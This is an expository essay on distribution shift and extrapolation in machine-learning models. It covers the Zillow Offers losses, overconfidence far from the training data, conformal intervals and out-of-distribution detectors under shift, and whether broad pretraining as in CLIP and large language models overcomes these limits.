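Many commentators attributed the closure of Zillow Offers to forecasting models that failed in a changing market. American home prices rose unusually fast in early 2021, then more slowly later that year. A model that had learned how prices moved during the boom could have continued to predict large increases, which would be an example of concept shift. But outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because Zillow has not published the forecasts behind its offers.

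Another explanation is that sellers knew more about their homes than the model did. Suppose two homes look identical in the data, but one is worth $280,000 and the other $320,000. The most accurate prediction the data allow is the conditional mean, $300,000. If Zillow offers that amount for each, the owner of the better home refuses and the owner of the worse one accepts. Zillow loses $20,000 on the home it buys, even though its predictions are correct on average. But this problem existed from the start of the business, so it does not by itself explain why the large losses came in 2021.

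Business decisions probably mattered too. According to press reports citing employees, managers had raised offers to buy more homes and catch up with Opendoor, a larger competitor. Zillow bought about 9,700 homes in the third quarter of 2021, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, and sold only about 3,000. Even a modest error in its price forecasts affected thousands of homes. Opendoor kept operating through the same market change, which suggests that the change alone did not force Zillow to close its home-buying business, although Opendoor also had heavy losses in 2022.

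These explanations are compatible. To measure how much each contributed, researchers would need to compare Zillow's original forecasts with its offers and the eventual sale prices, including those of homes whose owners rejected its offers.

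## Why the failure comes without warning, and how to detect it

In the winter of 2012–13, Google Flu Trends published its estimates in the same form as in earlier years, and the overestimates became visible only when the official figures arrived. Such failures typically come without warning because most fitted models treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same way. The grid operator's line multiplies the temperature by a slope and adds an intercept, whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 45. An image classifier applies the same weights to a papillon as to a bloodhound. Neither calculation compares the new input with the training data, so an unfounded prediction has the same form as a well-founded one.

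### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier's top probability can stay high when an input is far from the training data, so it may not signal doubt. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give e⁴ = 54.6, e¹ = 2.7 and e⁰ = 1, so the first label's probability is 54.6/58.3, or 94%. If the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, its probability rises to 99.7%. In a ReLU network, moving an input further out in the same direction can have this effect, because the scores eventually follow straight lines.

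Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the top probability approaches 100% as an input moves ever farther from the origin in almost any direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes each score as a linear function plus a constant within each region. A ray from the origin cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so it eventually stays in one region. There, the label whose score rises fastest has a lead over the others that grows without limit.

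The theorem requires that no two labels have scores with identical slopes in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. To test whether the result still matters for images, Hein and colleagues multiplied pictures of random noise by an increasing factor until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the pictures still received more than 95% confidence.

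Confidence was also high on real images that fit none of the labels. A network trained on ten categories of photographs had an average top probability of 95% on test images from those categories, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 76% on photographs of other things. The lower confidence on unfamiliar images fits the drift that Kang and colleagues described, but it is still far above the 10% appropriate for a guess among ten equally common categories.

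Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes an input reach the same confidence farther from the training data. Training the network to give equal probabilities on noise helped more. It cut the average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%, but left it at 76% on the other photographs.

### Error bars from past errors

A regression model's prediction often comes with an interval meant to contain the outcome, say, 95% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the width of this interval from the model's errors on past cases not used to fit it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple version. Suppose the grid operator sets aside 99 days and fits the model on the others. The operator sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and takes the 95th. If that error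 is 3 gigawatts, the interval for a new day is the prediction plus or minus 3 gigawatts. In general, for m days set aside and a miss rate of α, the operator takes the error at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.

The new day's error brings the total to 100. If all the days come independently from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains the actual demand. This holds regardless of the model's quality, although a poor model gets wide intervals.

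Conformal prediction relies on a new error being equally likely to take any rank among the past errors. A distribution shift breaks this, since the error on a 45-degree day may be far more likely to be the largest. For example, when a straight line is fitted to y = x² between 0 and 10, about 95% of its errors in that range are below 14.2. At x = 15, conformal prediction therefore gives 133 ± 14.2, or roughly 119 to 148. This interval misses the true value whether the curve continues to 225 or levels off at 100.

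Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If one day in ten is hot, intervals that contain the outcome on every mild day and on half of the hot days have 95% coverage. Coverage falls to 75% if half of the days become hot.

### Twelve kinds of error bar under increasing shift

Most comparisons of such intervals use random test sets, which satisfy the conformal assumption by design. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, instead tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under three conditions. The first was a random split. Under "soft shift", the test cases were weighted towards one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped with the training cases. Under "hard shift", five datasets had test cases entirely beyond the training range,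 such as concrete older than 28 days or a power plant's hottest hours. In the other two datasets, the inputs overlapped with the training data but the relationship changed, because jet engines developed a new kind of fault or an air-quality sensor entered its first winter.

The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the outcome, averaged over the datasets, for six of the methods. The last column gives the intervals' average width under hard shift, as a share of the outcome's range.

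| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Gaussian process with conformal widths | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Five neural networks combined | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Random forest predicting quantiles | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted trees with conformal widths | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Boosted trees predicting mean and spread | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

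Under hard shift, coverage was between 40% and 75% for all 11 methods that always gave an interval. It averaged 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two where the relationship changed.

Prediction intervals from tree-based models stay fixed beyond the training range, as the predictions themselves do. In one dataset, models predicted the heating needs of buildings with more glazing than any in training. Two of the tree methods predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%, while the actual average was 25.4. The tree methods' intervals contained 2% to 4% of the outcomes. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it set the interval widths using buildings on which the trees had been accurate.

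A Gaussian process's prediction intervals widen with distance from the training data, at a rate that depends on the kernel. With one kernel, the intervals for a ship's turbine contained every outcome but were uselessly wide, at twice the outcome's whole range. Choosing the kernel by its performance on held-out training data reduced coverage on the turbine data to 80%, but raised it from 8% to 48% on the heating data. Nothing in the training data indicated which kernel would work outside the training range.

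The combined networks start from different random weights, and their intervals widen where the networks' predictions differ. Under hard shift, predictions with wider intervals tended to have larger errors (median rank correlation 0.65), but the intervals contained only 60% of the outcomes. Interval width therefore ranked predictions by risk fairly well, although the intervals were too narrow overall. Multiplying all the widths by a constant might correct this, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a constant estimated from the training data would be large enough.

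Seven datasets with at most 3,000 training cases each are too few to rank the methods, and the researchers found no reliable difference in overall interval quality. Loss of coverage also occurs outside engineering. For predictions of whether a molecule can enter the brain, *KMM-CP* (2026) reports that conformal coverage was off by an average of 3 percentage points when the data were split at random and 46 when the test molecules were chemically different from the training molecules.

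### Measuring distance from the training data

Since the prediction itself gives no warning, analysts can check the input separately. For linear regression, the usual measure is leverage. With one input and n training cases, it is

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average training input. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025), leverage is that statistical software's default for detecting extrapolation in least-squares models. An analyst can flag any case with a higher leverage than every training case.

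With several inputs, leverage also detects unusual combinations. If equal numbers of training patients received treatment A, treatment B and neither, a patient given both has a leverage of 9/n, three times that of any training patient.

Leverage misses gaps in the middle of the data. If a record has equal numbers of cold winter days and hot summer days, leverage is lowest near the average of about 15 degrees, where the record has no days. Distance to the nearest training case would reveal this gap, but it is harder to interpret with thousands of inputs because the analyst must decide which differences matter.

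### Detectors for unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detectors score how unfamiliar each input seems and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Many base the score on an image classifier, using either its confidence or the distance between the new image's features and those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity measures whether an image comes from a different distribution.

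In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features. A detector that used feature distance to identify unfamiliar inputs had an AUC of 0.54, where random guessing would score 0.5.

Low confidence has a different weakness, because it measures doubt about which label is right. A familiar photograph can cause that doubt if it shows several objects, and an unfamiliar one may not cause any. In tests of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. *CORE* (2026) likewise notes that these detectors necessarily miss any unfamiliar image with a confident score, and finds that the performance of feature-based detectors varies most with the type of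 network.

Li and colleagues also tested an "other" label by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to label cups and skyscrapers "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Larger networks with broader training did better, but even the largest one tested represented some unfamiliar images with features that no detector could have told apart from those of familiar images.

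Detectors can still be useful despite these results. In Hein and colleagues' tests, the confidence of an ordinary digit classifier distinguished digits from pictures of clothing with an AUC of 0.97, and from handwritten letters with an AUC of 0.88. Detectors are most reliable for inputs that look very different from the training data, which are also the easiest for a person to notice.

A detector can also correctly identify a shift without showing how much it harms a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight models that predicted details of business orders, such as payment terms, before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the models predicted labels, conformal prediction gave sets of possible answers instead of intervals. Coverage, the share of sets that contained the correct answer, fell by 77 percentage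 points for one task and by 0.1 for another. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the size of the detected shift had almost no relation to the loss of coverage.

A model's reliance on its most important input was a better guide, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Relying on one input is risky if that input changes, as transaction numbers do. But the correlation was much weaker for random forests and neural networks, and one model that relied heavily on a single input lost almost no coverage.

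### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain when the past data are too thin to support an answer. Weighted conformal prediction does this automatically. It gives each past error the weight q(x)/p(x), as in the reweighting of hot days. The new case also gets a weight, but its error is unknown and could be arbitrarily large. If that weight exceeds 5% of the total, no finite interval can cover 95% of the total weight, so the method returns an infinite one.

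In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, this method abstained on 98% of cases in the five datasets that required extrapolation. Abstaining was reasonable because the past errors contain no information about those cases. Its few answers were not always reliable. For older concrete, it answered about eight cases per run, and its intervals contained the outcome in 67% of them.

The method also abstained often where the data did overlap. Under soft shift, it declined 54% of the heating cases and 76% of the cases in a small dataset on yachts. The weighted errors contained only as much information as 12 unweighted errors for heating and 7 for yachts. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones did not help. For each declined case, an engineer still has to take a measurement, add a safety margin or use judgement, so a method that abstains on most cases saves little work.

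### Holding out the edge of the data

Analysts can test for this failure before deployment by holding out cases outside the training range instead of random ones. In the x² example, nearest neighbour beats the straight line on random held-out cases because it is almost exact between 0 and 10. But if the analyst trains on inputs from 0 to 8 and tests at x = 10, where the outcome is 100, the line predicts 69 and nearest neighbour predicts 64, so the line does better. The line also does better at x = 15 if the curve continues.

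Garcia and Naets (2025) call this "leave-boundary-out" validation in *Beyond Limits*. In four engineering applications, models chosen this way consistently predicted better beyond the training range than models chosen with a typical split, but were somewhat less accurate within it. They were also usually simpler. Lawal and colleagues found that choosing settings on training data brought no consistent benefit under hard shift, but they did not hold out the edge of the training data when choosing, so the two results are compatible.

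Other researchers apply the idea to a particular direction of extrapolation. *A Bayesian Framework for Extrapolative Emulation of Spatially Gridded Simulation Data* (2026) holds out the most detailed available simulation and uses it to choose settings for predicting even more detailed ones. *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), a study of fusion experiments, holds out cases near the edge of the data because randomly chosen cases cannot identify models that get worse there. The study describes this method as suitable when the direction of extrapolation is known, but not for arbitrary shifts.

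The held-out cases should also differ from the training cases in the way future cases will. For the jet engines, Lawal and colleagues compared holding out whole engines with holding out random measurements from every engine. Holding out random measurements made the errors look too small, because the model had already trained on the same engines. Coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90% for one conformal method, and from 90% to 78% in the stage of engine life where it was lowest.

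Edge validation assumes that the pattern near the edge continues beyond it. In the x² example, it would choose the quadratic, which is wrong by 125 at x = 15 if the curve levels off at x = 10. Holding out the latest period has the same limitation. It can reveal a gradual change that has already begun, but the air-quality sensor's readings before December showed no sign of the change that came in winter.

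### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged. New air conditioning changes electricity demand on hot days but not the temperatures, so any check that uses only temperature gives the same results as before. This applies to leverage, input-based detectors and the weights in weighted conformal prediction.

In practice the inputs often change too, but this doesn't show whether or how their relationship to the outcome has changed. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the air-quality sensor's winter readings were outside the earlier range. Weighted conformal prediction still abstained on 68% of the winter readings, because the combinations of inputs differed from the earlier ones. It would have done the same even if the relationship between the readings and the pollution had not changed.

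The operator needs outcomes to detect concept shift. Valid 95% intervals should miss about one day in 20. If five of the next 20 hot days fall outside their intervals, the probability of at least that many misses by chance is about 0.3%, provided the days are independent. The operator can then widen the intervals or retrain the model. Lee found that a method which adjusts its prediction sets as outcomes arrive could restore coverage after a severe shift, but the sets became much less informative.

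Outcomes can cost too much to collect routinely. In the air-quality data, the Gaussian process's intervals contained only 69% to 74% of the outcomes in each month from December to March. Lawal and colleagues could calculate these percentages because a certified analyser stood next to the cheap sensor. A city that installed the sensor to avoid buying an analyser would have had no outcomes to check the intervals against.

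## Whether broader training data removes the problem

Detecting a shift does not help a model handle it, so developers can also try to prevent the problem by training on data so varied that few future cases fall outside it. Large language models and web-trained image models such as CLIP take this approach furthest, because their training data covers much of what people have put online. Researchers disagree about how much broad data solves the problem rather than just hiding it.

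### The sceptical argument

Sceptics argue roughly as follows:

1. A large model is a function fitted to past data.
2. A fitted function is reliable only near its training data.
3. A large model is therefore unreliable on anything new.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made an early version of this argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them an odd number such as 1111, they tended to answer 1110. The last digit of the output had been 0 in every training example, and nothing in the data linked it to the last digit of the input.

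François Chollet, a software engineer, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can reach almost any level of skill on a known task by adding training data, so high skill on a benchmark is little evidence of how a system will cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They suggest that a transformer's ability to learn from a few examples may depend more on what its training data cover than on a general ability to generalise.

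Large language models fit past data during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. Pretraining uses the same logarithmic loss as a classifier, so the models learn conditional probabilities. Later stages of training can work differently.

Fitted functions can sometimes be reliable far from their training data. Linear regression predicted the weights of molecules heavier than any in its training data, and networks with a built-in minimum operation found shortest routes on maps larger than those they were trained on. Both models already had a form that suited the task, and most learners fail to extrapolate without one.

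Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also depend on the assumption that whatever is new to people is far from the training data. Broad training data can make this assumption false.

### How breadth turns extrapolation into interpolation

If Marcus had included odd numbers in the training data, copying the last digit would have been an ordinary interpolation task for his networks. Similarly, GraphCast forecast record rainfall in Dubai after training on similar storms elsewhere.

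Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show the effect in a very small experiment. They trained 100 networks to output 0 when the input was 0 and 1 when the input was 1. All of them learned this, but their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 differed widely, depending only on the random starting weights. When they added a little random noise to the training inputs, so that the data covered more than two points, the predictions in between became much more consistent.

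Breadth can also teach a model how patterns tend to continue. Suppose a model has trained on many complete curves, and that of those following y = x² up to x = 10, 80% continued and 20% levelled off. For a new curve with data only up to 10, the prediction at x = 15 with the lowest expected squared error is

0.8 × 225 + 0.2 × 100 = 200.

The point x = 15 is outside the new curve's own data, but the model was trained on curves of this kind. It learned its assumption about extrapolation from those curves, so the analyst does not have to supply one. That assumption can still be wrong. If the new curve comes from a field where most curves level off, 200 is a poor prediction, and the failure comes from a distribution shift in the mix of curves.

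### Accuracy on the line

A larger dataset is not necessarily a broader one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) studied the difference by comparing each model's accuracy on held-out data with its accuracy on data from a changed setting. It covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to the large image networks of the time.

After a rescaling, the two accuracies had an almost linear relationship across models, with an R² of 0.997 for a newly collected set of small photographs and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The rescaling uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out differences between accuracies close to 100%.

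Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which such a line arises. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier whose training did not depend on that direction,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

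If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on old data gets about 82% on new data, and one with 99% gets about 95%. Models that are more accurate on old data are also more accurate on new data, but every model better than chance loses some accuracy on new data.

This is evidence that good results on old data help predict results on new data. Varying the amount of training data from 1% to 80% of one dataset moved the models along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on new data, but not above it. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on new data only as much as the higher held-out accuracy would predict.

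Under some shifts, performance on familiar data did not have a clear linear relationship with performance on new data. In tumour detection from tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. For wildlife photographs, a linear fit between performance at familiar and new camera locations had an R² of only 0.54 among models trained from scratch. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line more closely on the wildlife photographs, but on the satellite images they followed the same line as models trained from scratch.

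### What made CLIP more robust

CLIP was an early model that scored well above the line on several tests. Ordinary ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP models lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on the old data.

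CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including its use of captions. To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on these photographs with the Flickr text and another with ordinary labels. Models from the two sets that were equally accurate on ImageNet were also about equally accurate on test sets that differed from it, so captions alone did not make the models more robust.

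The researchers then kept a broader set of images but removed most of the language. They pretrained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without text, then trained it to classify the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Changes to the wording of the labels and to the loss function did not explain CLIP's advantage either, and earlier work had ruled out dataset size alone as the explanation.

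Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of the robustness gains. Their experiments show that the choice of training images mattered, but not which property of the images was responsible. Images collected from the web might help because their variety teaches the model more general features, or because they include the same kinds of picture as the test.

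*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* describes a CLIP model retrained without the web images closest to the test sketches. It still classified 45% of the sketches correctly, while an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%. This seemed to suggest that CLIP had learned general features, but many other sketches remained in its training data.

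Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, closed this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier removal, more than ten million, were still renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on cleaned test sets.

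| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalising to new styles. Their conclusion holds for much of CLIP's advantage on sketches and paintings, but the model trained only on photographs still did far better than chance on renditions. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

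The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers expect it to persist at larger scales, but that is an extrapolation from sets much smaller than the 400 million images OpenAI used to train the original CLIP.

Broader training data makes fewer cases new, and it can also improve predictions for some cases that remain new. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared CLIP models trained mostly on natural images with models trained on many styles, leaving out the style used for testing. The models trained on many styles generalised better to the missing one.

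### Function types missing from pretraining

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the user's prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested whether this lets a model learn tasks unlike those in its training data. They trained transformers on numbers instead of words, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs of one randomly chosen function, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it.

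The transformers did very well on the types of function they had been trained on. One was trained on two types of linear function with 20 inputs, those that used all the inputs and those that used only two. Given 16 examples of a new function of either type, it predicted about as well as models trained only on that type, so it had in effect identified the type from the examples. A model trained only on functions that used two inputs did poorly on functions that used all 20, even though both types are linear.

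The researchers also trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves, then gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. Similarly, the model handled waves with fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones, which appeared in only about 100 of its billion training sequences.

Müller and colleagues dispute the claim that transformers cannot combine function types. They trained one on waves and sloping lines, and it correctly predicted a wave with a slight slope. They explain this by treating the model as an approximation to Bayesian averaging:

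p(y | x, data) = Σ p(y | x, l) · p(l | data),

where each l is one function from training and p(l | data) is its probability given the examples in the prompt. The average of a wave and a sloping line is a sloping wave, so the model can predict a shape that it never saw. The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests, because Müller and colleagues used a slight slope and Yadlowsky and colleagues also got reasonable predictions when one type of function dominated.

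Averaging over possible answers can make predictions worse as data accumulates if the correct answer is not among them. Müller and colleagues give the example of a learner that allows for only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 60%, and initially assigns them equal probability. The coin it observes is fair. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the learner assigns the 60% coin about twice the probability of the other, and its average prediction is 49.8%, almost exactly right. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, it assigns nearly all the probability to the 60% coin and predicts 60%. Some materials models likewise got worse with more data when the test materials lay outside what the data covered.

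These transformers were tiny by current standards, with about 10 million parameters in Yadlowsky and colleagues' main experiments. Their training data was also far simpler than text. In text, tasks overlap and a "type of function" has no clear boundary. The experiments show that in-context learning can depend heavily on what the training data covers, but they don't show where the limits lie for a large language model.

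### Predicting orbits without learning gravitation

A model might predict correctly beyond its training data if it learned the law that produced the data. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later derived those shapes from a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would also progress from orbits to the underlying law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems held out of training.

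The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found the correct law each time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the masses, velocities and relative positions directly.

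Tests with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and at least about 90% of the networks' top choices were legal. When the researchers then trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves does not require telling such boards apart, so the training loss does not penalize a network for confusing them. Similarly, the classifier discards information about pupils because ears already separate dogs from cats.

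The orbit experiment is strong evidence that a model can predict held-out data almost perfectly without having learned the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about how the model would predict unusual orbits, because the force test required the model to learn a new task. The result also depends on the network's design. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to the network's inductive biases to explain why the transformer failed despite 20 billion tokens of training data.

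### Unfamiliar games and research mathematics

Evidence from the largest current systems gives much less support to the sceptical conclusion. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds benchmarks for tasks that a system has not practised. Its ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that no leading model scored above about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this model had scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games.

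AI performance in mathematics has risen similarly. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier. In October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that an unreleased model had produced 722 mathematical manuscripts. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

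These results contradict the claim that large models fail on anything new, at least if "new" means a game or problem whose solution was not available to copy. They don't show how far the tasks were from the training data, because the developers have not disclosed that data. A company could have trained its model on thousands of games similar to ARC's published examples, and a new proof may combine known methods.

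A sceptic can therefore maintain that these systems still interpolate. But if the only evidence that a task was near the training data is that the model solved it, no success could count against the sceptic's argument. The orbit and function experiments avoid this circularity because the researchers knew what was in the training data, but they used much smaller models. Removing a whole area of mathematics from a large model's training data and then testing the model on it would be more informative, but outsiders cannot run that experiment on undisclosed data.

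The ARC score also depends on more than the fitted function. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with different connecting software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model during a long game. Training data cannot explain that 37-point difference, since the model was the same.

### Learning from attempts, searching and using tools

Pretraining fits a model with parameters θ to examples that already exist, by minimising the average of −log p_θ(y | x) over past inputs x and outputs y. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model produce its own outputs and rewards the good ones. It maximises

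E[ R(x, y) ], with y drawn from p_θ(y | x),

where R is the reward, such as 1 for a proof that passes a check and 0 for one that fails. The examples now come from the model's own attempts, and an attempt can earn a reward even if nobody has ever written anything like it.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself instead of studying past human games. It became stronger than the programs that had beaten the best human players, but its training data were still limited to the positions that arose in its own games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a later program that also learned mainly from self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into unusual positions, although it was not a strong player in general.

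Search can make a model useful even when a single attempt usually fails. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a computer can check each one. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful kind of attempt more common. But both methods work only if some attempts succeed. Broad pretraining still matters because if the chance per attempt were one in a billion, 500 attempts would almost certainly produce nothing.

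Tools can remove the need to extrapolate a calculation. The networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on y = x² for small x were far off at x = 200. A language model that can run code only needs to recognise the task as squaring a number, which is familiar from its training data. The code then returns 40,000, and would be just as accurate for a number a million times larger.

The model still has to choose the right program. If the data stop at x = 10 and the curve might level off there, code can compute x² exactly, but x² may be the wrong formula beyond that point. With a proof checker or a game, a system can test as many attempts as it needs to before anyone relies on the answer. But a system forecasting a city's electricity demand on its first 45-degree day could not test its forecast until that day came, although it could look up what happened in hotter cities.
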